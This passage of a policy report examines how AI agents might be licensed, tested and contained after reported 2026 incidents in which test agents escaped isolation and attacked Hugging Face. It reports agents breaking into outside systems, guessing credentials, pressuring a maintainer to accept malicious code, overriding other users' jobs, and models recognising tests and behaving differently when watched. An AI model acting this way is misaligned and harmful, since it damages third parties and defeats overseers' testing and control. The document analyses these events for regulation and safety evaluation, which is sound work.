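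The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had still not received a vote a year later. The senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

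The talks between Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar could produce a much stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government would get. The draft would override state AI laws, so California, New York and Illinois might lose their disclosure rules in exchange for a federal power to block models.

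Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would suspend state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language on model containment to the bill after the Hugging Face attack.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' victories should help, because the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, who will probably become its chair, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But in September Trump, who would have to sign any bill, called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

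### China's assessment before public release

Trump's claim in the same post that China would be "doing absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI" conflicts with China's existing rules. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to go through a government process before the public can use them. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

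The developer tests its own service and writes a security assessment, then files it, with details of the model and its training data, with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there check the file and may test the model with their own questions before the application goes to the national office. The law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't lawfully launch a service of this kind until it has completed the process. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

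A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

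An agent that produces text for the Chinese public would normally need to go through this process, although the 2023 measures don't mention agents. But the question bank tests what a model says, so an agent could pass and still break into a server to finish a task. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have applied to anything like the Hugging Face prototype.

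China's example is fairly good evidence that a government can require prior approval on a large scale without stopping its industry, since Chinese developers have continued to release capable models. It is much weaker evidence that approval would make agents safer, because the Chinese state knows which answers it wants from a model and can set a numerical pass mark for them, while nobody has an equivalent pass mark for an agent with a browser and a user's password.

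### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicine, where a company can't sell a new drug just because its own scientists think it is safe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is involved from an early stage.

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks to try the drug on people. It can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
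2. The company runs trials on progressively larger groups, from a few dozen people to several thousand. It chooses the main trials' endpoints in advance, for example how many patients are alive after two years.
3. The FDA's own scientists examine the data and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. For a completely new drug, this usually takes about a year.
4. After approval, the company must report side effects, and it needs permission for major changes to the way it makes the drug.

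A company seeking FDA approval runs and pays for its own trials. The FDA provides independence by setting the rules and judging the results, so a licensing system for AI agents wouldn't necessarily need a government laboratory to repeat every test.

The products themselves are less comparable. A tablet sold five years after approval contains the same molecule as the ones in the trial, but an agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or a customer connects a new tool. These changes can have large effects. In tests after the July attack, OpenAI found that a model was far less prone to attack when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software, so an agent that passed a review inside ChatGPT might do much worse in a customer's own software.

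Drug trials also have endpoints that doctors broadly accept, whereas evaluators have no agreed measure of whether an agent is safe. A general-purpose agent has no single use against which to weigh its risks. Unlike a drug, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment.

Regulators have a way to deal with products that change. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a plan describing future updates and how the company will test them, and updates within the plan don't need a new application. An agent's licence could similarly let the developer connect the agent to a calendar without further approval, but require a new review before giving it a code terminal or access to bank accounts. This would help with the developer's own updates, but less with the thousands of tools that customers might connect.

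The first step may be the most useful part of the comparison, because drug companies need permission to run the risky trial itself. Hugging Face, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

### Slowing development to make time for tests

Some people doubt that any review can keep up with the current speed of development. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In that time they would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly. Developers did not stop, and no government imposed a moratorium.

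The idea returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. Solender reports that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly expressed fears that month about the existential risks of their companies' products. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company might call for regulation because it wants to slow down but would fall behind its competitors if it did so alone.

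While officials spend a month reviewing one model, its developer can keep training the next one and can use the model under review to help. The review delays the public's access, but by the end the developer's most capable model may be even further ahead of the available tests. Limiting the pace of development would give evaluators a chance to catch up, which a licence doesn't.

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 show that short stops are possible, but the company chose when to stop and when to restart. An enforced slowdown would need a rule for restarting, and a fixed end date is a poor rule because more time only helps if people use it to develop the tests. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended that September, and three years later the network of government testing institutes still had no agreed best practice for evaluating agents.

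### Objections and replies

A review as long as the FDA's would have kept Astra off the market until around August 2027. People would have lost nearly a year of its benefits, including help with finding and fixing security flaws before attackers exploit them. They would lose much less under a short review with a deadline, but the law has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. It could let the model go on sale, so that officials could stop a release only by rejecting it in time, or it could keep the model off the market, which would allow an understaffed office to hold up the whole industry.

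Licensing may protect the companies it is supposed to control from competition, because Google can afford lawyers and withstand a long delay more easily than a start-up can. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no exemption for small companies. It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold as a developer, so a small firm that retrained a very large open model could face the bill's fine of at least $1 million a day. A revenue threshold like California's would fix this, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous agent. It might be better to let a firm that modifies a model rely on the original developer's evaluation and test only what it has changed.

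Official approval may persuade customers to trust an agent more than the tests justify. OpenAI's own test made Astra look much better than the UK institute's simulations did, so a licence based on OpenAI's test alone could have been seriously misleading. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing what it tested and making the approval expire. The danger is still a strong objection to licensing agents now, but a weaker one to compulsory evaluation, because an evaluator can describe what remains uncertain without having to declare the agent safe.

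A company that dislikes one country's rules can launch in another. The House of Commons committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's legal reach. It also warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to control after release. If the UK refused to approve such a model, the refusal would do little to stop people from downloading it from a server abroad.

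A large market can still influence companies that want to sell there, and several countries acting together would have more influence than Australia or the UK alone. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Australian review wants developers to set up research and training in the country, partly to give the government more leverage over them. Secret national arrangements could hinder cooperation between countries. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, institutes like the UK's might have to wait for the US government before testing an American model.

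Even a strict licence shared by many countries would not cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

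## Whether the rules should reach a model that is still being tested

The EU's AI Act is structured like a product safety law, so many of its rules apply only when a company offers something for sale or use. The Hugging Face attack arose from a test, and OpenAI never meant to turn the main model behind it into a product. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. The European Commission, however, believes developers' duties start with training. The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on which view is right, and any legislature writing a new law has to decide whether its rules cover models before they are offered for sale or use.

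### The research exemption

In the version in force since amendments in July 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 2* contains two exclusions for research.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI might argue that a research prototype qualifies, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads the exclusion narrowly. The act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so the chapter borrows a distinction based on scale and purpose from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research aims to develop a product or improve how a company makes it. By analogy, training a small model to study one kind of failure would be scientific research,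 but finding a better way to train the next commercial model would not.

The prototype would probably fail this test. It was comparable in scale to a commercial model, the conditions were clearly not controlled, and a company that sells models is likely to use what it learns from such experiments. The analogy has limits, though, because large projects can still be research. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, and physicists clearly use it for science.

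Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion isn't limited to scientific research, because Recital 25, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's aims, extends it to product-oriented work.

The legal terms are broader than they sound. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model or system available on the EU market. The supply must be part of a commercial activity but can be free of charge, so a free chatbot counts. "Putting into service" applies to an AI system (a model and the software around it) and includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU.

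Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they might not apply to the prototype even if Article 2(8) didn't exist.

### Can an escape count as real-world testing?

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted in the real world, but that alone does not meet the definition.

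An unplanned escape doesn't fit this definition well. "With a view to" describes an aim, and OpenAI aimed to keep its agents inside. A system's intended purpose is the use its developer specifies, for example in instructions or sales material, and a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release presumably had neither. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, which sets detailed rules for real-world tests, is also written for organised trials. It applies to certain high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and requires a written testing plan, which an unplanned escape would not have.

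There is still a respectable argument that an escape should count as a real-world test. Real-world tests presumably lose the exclusion because they can affect people outside the laboratory, as the July test did, and EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly. Not counting escapes would also reward carelessness, because a company that openly plans a trial would have to follow the rules while one that lets its agents out through poor security would not. The July test also didn't end when the agents crossed the boundary, since they were still running as part of OpenAI's evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face.

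The definition's wording favours the companies when an agent breaks out of an environment they meant to isolate. Their position is weaker if they knowingly gave it internet access. Soares reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Google had apparently allowed the model online, and the live internet is hard to describe as a simulated environment. Anthropic's case is somewhere in between, because its test machines were online by mistake.

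Even if the Commission won this argument and brought the test back within the act, it would gain little, because it would still have to show which duty the company broke. Article 60 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models, a category that excludes prototypes.

### Duties from the start of training

The European Commission relies on a different part of the law. It told Soares that the developer of an advanced model must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same starting point.

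Those guidelines are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* traces the idea of duties throughout a model's life to Recitals 114 and 115. But a recital can't override an article, and Recital 97 says instead that developers' obligations for general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market.

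The articles themselves give the Commission better support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission about a very large model can also arise long before release, which would make little sense if the act did not apply to a model until it went on sale.

Perhaps the most natural way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as covering the whole life of any model that eventually reaches the market. A company would then have to assess the risks of training a model it plans to sell, but not one it will never sell. However, a company may not know during training which of its models it will release. If a test went badly wrong, it could shelve the model and argue that the duties had never applied. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far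 the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing.

### Two models in the same test

The Hugging Face attack shows how Article 2(8) could treat two models differently even when they are in the same test. OpenAI ran the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, and agents using both models took part in the break-in. If one of the partners that received GPT-5.6 in late June was in the EU, the model was probably on the market by the time of the attack on 11 July, so Article 2(8) would no longer have exempted tests of it.

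The Commission could then pursue OpenAI over the agents that copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, because those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have a much weaker case over the prototype, even though the prototype was responsible for most of the activity and the distinction between the models would not matter to Hugging Face.

The prototype might still count as being on the market in two ways. The first is that OpenAI may have made it from the same large training run as a model it already sold in the EU, in which case the Commission could argue that the prototype was another version of that model. Orrick explains that the Commission's rule, which treats everything made from one training run as a single model, applies to work done before release as well as after. The prototype's similarity in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't settle whether the two share a training run, but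 OpenAI's training records should.

The other depends on whether OpenAI's staff used the prototype for their work. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that this can include a system that only the developer's own staff use, for example in an office in the EU. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A coding agent that writes much of a company's commercial software would probably not qualify. But the chapter concludes that testing before internal use remains exempt, so a prototype that OpenAI had only run on benchmarks would stay outside the act.

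### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The European Commission says that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for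 technology, told the panel that the first requests to developers of advanced models asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape, so the Commission evidently considers containment part of its remit.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

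Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory avoids the argument about real-world testing because it concerns what the companies did before their agents got out. OpenAI's case provides plenty of evidence for it, because the company restarted its evaluations on 7 July despite warning signs since May. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, required it to find the risks acceptable before continuing, and the Commission could ask how it reached that judgement.

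Lawyers doubt that the act reaches this far, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Anyone arguing that it does must get around the research exemption in Article 2(8), either by relying on the Commission's view that duties begin with training or by focusing on models already on sale. The second argument could make Anthropic the easier target, even though its agents didn't break through a barrier. One of its models was Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial product, and the exemption wouldn't help if Anthropic was already selling it in the EU when the tests took place.

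Both companies could also object that the tests took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the Commission fines either company, that company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which could settle what the exemption covers.

### Where a new law could start

A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a clear starting point. The table assumes that all the models were large enough for the law to apply.

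| Duties begin at | Incidents covered | Incidents missed or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | All five | None |
| A capability threshold, set at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack, and probably the prototype's | Any that involved only weaker models |
| Internal deployment | Any involving a model that staff already used for work | RubyGems, apparently a training run; the prototype, unless staff used it |
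| Release | Those involving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, if they were already on sale | The prototype, Anthropic's research model and probably RubyGems |

Release is easy to identify, and a rule that first applies then leaves researchers alone. But such a rule would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. As Küsters points out, the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release, so the developer's duties would begin after some of the riskiest work was over.

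Rules covering **internal deployment** would apply to models that companies use but don't sell. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones on average. California already asks large developers for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A rule on internal deployment might have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, though it isn't clear whether anyone was using that agent for work. Such a rule would do little about tests run before staff start using a model.

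Reserving the strictest duties for models above a capability threshold makes sense in principle, but a developer usually has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, and the test can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, so a duty that applied only after the results would have come too late. Such a duty would also give companies a reason to test less thoroughly. One solution is to assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor until tests show otherwise. OpenAI's new rule on when to use its monitors already relies on a similar comparison, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

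Applying the rules from the start of training would cover the most models. Developers know roughly how much computing power a large training run will need, so they can tell in advance whether a law based on computing power applies. But they would have to assess models before anyone knows what they can do, including many that they later abandon.

The case for exempting research is stronger than the summer's events might suggest. Recital 25 bases the EU's exemption on respect for the freedom of science, and academics worry that the exemption is too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers may become liable when they publish models or code alongside their papers, as many do on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A high computing threshold would spare most universities but wouldn't help safety researchers at the large companies.

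Some of those researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, for example by giving a model a hidden goal to see whether auditors can find it. A rule against training any model with dangerous tendencies would stop this work, which is meant to make later models safer. Heavy paperwork for every test could also lead companies to run fewer tests and so know less about the models they release.

These are good objections to making researchers justify what they study, but they are much weaker against a duty to contain and monitor agents, because a researcher can study a deceptive model without letting it reach somebody else's server. The early duties could therefore be narrow. A developer would have to contain and monitor its agents from the start of training, assess the wider risks before its staff began using the model, and publish its findings at release.

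EU chemicals law relaxes some obligations for small-scale scientific research if it takes place in controlled conditions. An AI law could likewise exempt testing from most of its rules for as long as the developer kept the agents isolated. Such a law would have covered the Hugging Face test without requiring OpenAI to get approval for it. The law would still have to define isolation, since OpenAI believed that its agents had no direct access to the internet.

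## Which environments and conditions a test must cover

An exemption for isolated tests would give companies a good reason to isolate their agents. Isolation protects outsiders but limits what a test can reveal. For example, an agent without internet access can't attack anyone online, so its testers don't learn whether it would do so if it had access.

### Realism and containment

AISI's cybersecurity challenge in July illustrates this conflict. The agent could press a software maintainer to accept malicious code only because the testers had given it internet access. In a closed environment, it would have had nobody to press unless the testers had thought to simulate a maintainer who answers messages. But with the connection open, a real person who had never agreed to take part had to deal with the agent, and the outcome depended on that person's refusal.

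Isolation can also reveal to a capable model that it is being tested, because a closed environment contains invented companies, nearly empty inboxes and tools that return canned answers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that this can distort the result in either direction. A model that detects the test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. Even an attack in an obviously fake environment is therefore hard to interpret, since the same model might not attack a real company.

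Testers can reduce the conflict by working in stages. They might start with fake tools in a closed environment, move on to copies of real websites, and connect the agent to the live internet only if the earlier stages went well and someone is watching. They can also make tests more realistic by basing them on ordinary work. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them again in its test software. If a model identifies these genuine tasks as a test, the cause is probably something in the software.

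Tests can only be so realistic, though. According to the case study, many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. If a model is suddenly put in charge of something very important, that gives it good evidence that it is being tested, however well the testers have built the environment.

### What a rule could specify

A rule could set the agent's **network access** during testing. Testers can cut the agent off, give it recorded copies of websites, allow a list of approved addresses or open the whole internet. If they cut it off, they can't see what it would do with things it finds online, such as the exposed login details that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. The agent may also be unable to do its task, as happened when OpenAI asked an agent to fill in a spreadsheet from documents it couldn't open. A sensible rule would require testers to check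 that the agent can finish its task with the access it has, or record that they made the task impossible on purpose.

With simulated accounts, an agent can send money or private data to a stranger without anybody losing anything. The main thing missing from these tests is the activity of other people, such as years of messages, late replies from colleagues, and access rights that somebody forgot to remove. A reasonable compromise is to create test accounts on a real service, with the provider's consent, so that the agent interacts with real software but not real customers.

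An agent's tools limit what it can do, so a test that gives it too few understates the danger. A model that does no harm with a calendar might take over a server if given a code terminal. A developer can't test every combination of tools that customers might connect, but it can test the most powerful combinations it allows.

A developer needs to test an agent both with its safeguards on, to learn whether they work, and with them off, to learn what happens when they fail. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, so giving outside testers both is practical.

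The **length of a run** matters because a short run misses whatever an agent does after its first ideas fail. In AISI's simulated network attack, performance was still improving at the token limit. Testers also need long tasks, because they can't find the limits of a model that completes every task in the set. METR (2026) said in a March note that none of the roughly 230 tasks in its set would take a person more than 30 hours. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

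A rule could also specify whether developers must test one agent or many. If it doesn't, they will probably test one, because that is cheaper and the results are easier to interpret.

**Isolating the test environment** protects people outside the test, who bear the risk if a rule doesn't require it. Testers should check the barriers before each series of runs. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and trying to open an ordinary website from one of them would presumably have revealed this.

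Isolation alone is not enough, however. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motives. Cotra wants developers to build models that aren't motivated to cheat. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, so a rule on isolation should also require monitoring and a person with the authority to stop the run.

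Current rules cover these conditions unevenly. None of the three American state laws requires any of them, and China's question bank tests a model's answers rather than an agent's actions.

| Condition | The EU's code of practice | Other rules, promises and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Indirectly, through the tools that customers are likely to use | The White House accord promises that models won't access systems in unintended ways |
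| Real or simulated accounts | Indirectly, in the same way | The AI Act requires a written plan for real-world trials of certain high-risk systems |
| Tools | Yes, the kinds of tools and software that customers are likely to use | None |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes, the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the setting and justify it |
| Length of run | No fixed length, but the evaluation team must have enough time | None |
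| One agent or many | Arguably, if customers are likely to run the product as a team | None |
| Isolation | Yes, for unreleased models, mainly to stop them copying themselves out | The European Commission has asked developers whether models run in environments they can't escape, as Constantin reports |

The European code is the only text in the table that covers nearly all the conditions, but it usually states an aim and leaves the details to the developer. It is weakest on groups of agents.

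### What tests of a single agent miss

Two studies from autumn 2026 give good reasons to doubt that agents who behave well individually will also behave well as a team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

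The software tasks each set two goals that no agent could fully meet at once. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated only 27, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

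Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The other software task gave a very different ranking. The agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, attracting as many views as possible while keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17. A regulator would have thought Mythos Preview the safest of the five to use in a team after seeing only the news task, but the least safe after seeing only the sepsis task.

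Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it would miss patients, and fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the results of the news task much less well.

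Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to give everyone a written safety specification. A team's test results therefore also depend on how the developer organised the agents, and a customer who organises the same agents differently may get worse behaviour than the test showed.

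The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. A team whose agents could message one another achieved 30 per cent, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7 per cent.

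Some of the behaviour could not appear in a test of one agent with one user. For example, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 agents never did. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent, so results from a small team may be of little use in predicting how a large one behaves.

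Communication between agents didn't always help. In a setting where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and about 70 per cent with them. In another, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and often placed the order before reading a message that would have changed it. A simple software change fixed a good part of this problem, which had looked like bad judgement. When the researchers reran failed cases but blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent in a plain rerun.

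Neither study involved an escape. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured how well groups performed, and the agents in the sepsis task made a poor trade-off rather than breaking a rule. The studies are strong evidence that results for one agent don't carry over to a group, but weak evidence that groups are more likely to escape. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for the second claim, though it is a single case.

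### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent attempts a break-in with probability *p* each time it runs, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that it behaves well in one run is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it behaves well in all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in needs enough runs to bring this number down to 0.05:

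*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* runs.

A developer that has seen 300 runs without a break-in can rule out break-in rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. If the true rate were just under 1 per cent, the developer should expect almost 300 break-ins in 30,000 runs. That number of runs is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July.

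Common behaviour takes far fewer runs to find than rare behaviour. In AISI's challenge, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. A tester would need about 36 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that frequent. A company that did only ten runs would miss it 43 per cent of the time, and could then report a clean result in good faith. Anthropic found that models had reached outside systems in about one run in 23,500. A tester would need roughly 70,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing an event that rare even once.

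OpenAI found that the rate of attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. If an agent attacks in 1 per cent of runs under harsh conditions and 0.01 per cent in the finished product, a tester needs about 300 runs to find the behaviour under harsh conditions and about 30,000 to find it in the product. This is a strong argument for harsh tests, as long as nobody treats the resulting rate as an estimate of how often the agent will attack in ordinary use.

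Cost is a fair objection to a high minimum number of runs. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 300 attempts at its simulated network would use up to 30 billion tokens. Paliskara and colleagues report that an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through the 74 scenarios in their public benchmark, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 300 runs of an average scenario would use about 14 billion. A university could hardly afford this, but Anthropic had 141,006 evaluation runs to review, so the largest developers already test on this scale. A rule could tie the number of runs to the possible harm, requiring a few dozen if the agent could cause a nuisance and thousands if it could attack somebody's network.

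### When one run affects another

The formula multiplies together each agent's chance of behaving well, which is valid only if the agents don't influence one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages and mostly joined in quickly, so their behaviour was closer to one event than to hundreds of separate ones.

Statisticians have a standard correction for correlation within groups. If *n* agents work in groups of *m*, and the correlation between members of the same group is *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent agents. About 1,200 agents were in contact during OpenAI's test. With a correlation of only 0.1, a group that size would provide about as much information as 10 independent agents, and 10 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. The true correlation is unknown, but how quickly the agents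 joined suggests that it was much higher.

Groups also give rare behaviour more chances to start. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would try to break out when working alone. A tester who ran 300 separate agents would see no attempt about 74 per cent of the time. In a group of 1,200, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one agent tries, even before the agents influence one another. If that agent succeeds and tells the others how, the whole group adopts a behaviour that most testers would have missed.

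This problem can arise even when agents don't communicate, because copies of one model tend to react to the same information in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between two services and could complete all their jobs only if enough of them chose each one. The agents in a group received either the same number or different numbers. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly, which a tester who counted only individual choices would have missed.

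*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar effect with a warning about traffic. More than half of the 240 human participants, but none of the agents, averaged less than 60 minutes. The paper attributes the agents' persistent avoidance of the emptier road to the combination of similar models and shared information, and recommends testing populations of agents.

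A rule on sample size should count groups of agents rather than individual agents. If customers will run a product as a team of eight, 300 clean runs means 300 separate teams, or 2,400 agents. Testers should also vary the tasks, because 300 attempts at the same task mostly show how the team performs on that task. METR's March note identified the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its measurements.

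### Models that recognise a test

If an agent behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, repeating tests it recognises won't show how it behaves in deployment.

According to Li and colleagues, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in 2025. Li and colleagues extended that work in September 2026. They showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked in several ways which kind each one was. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

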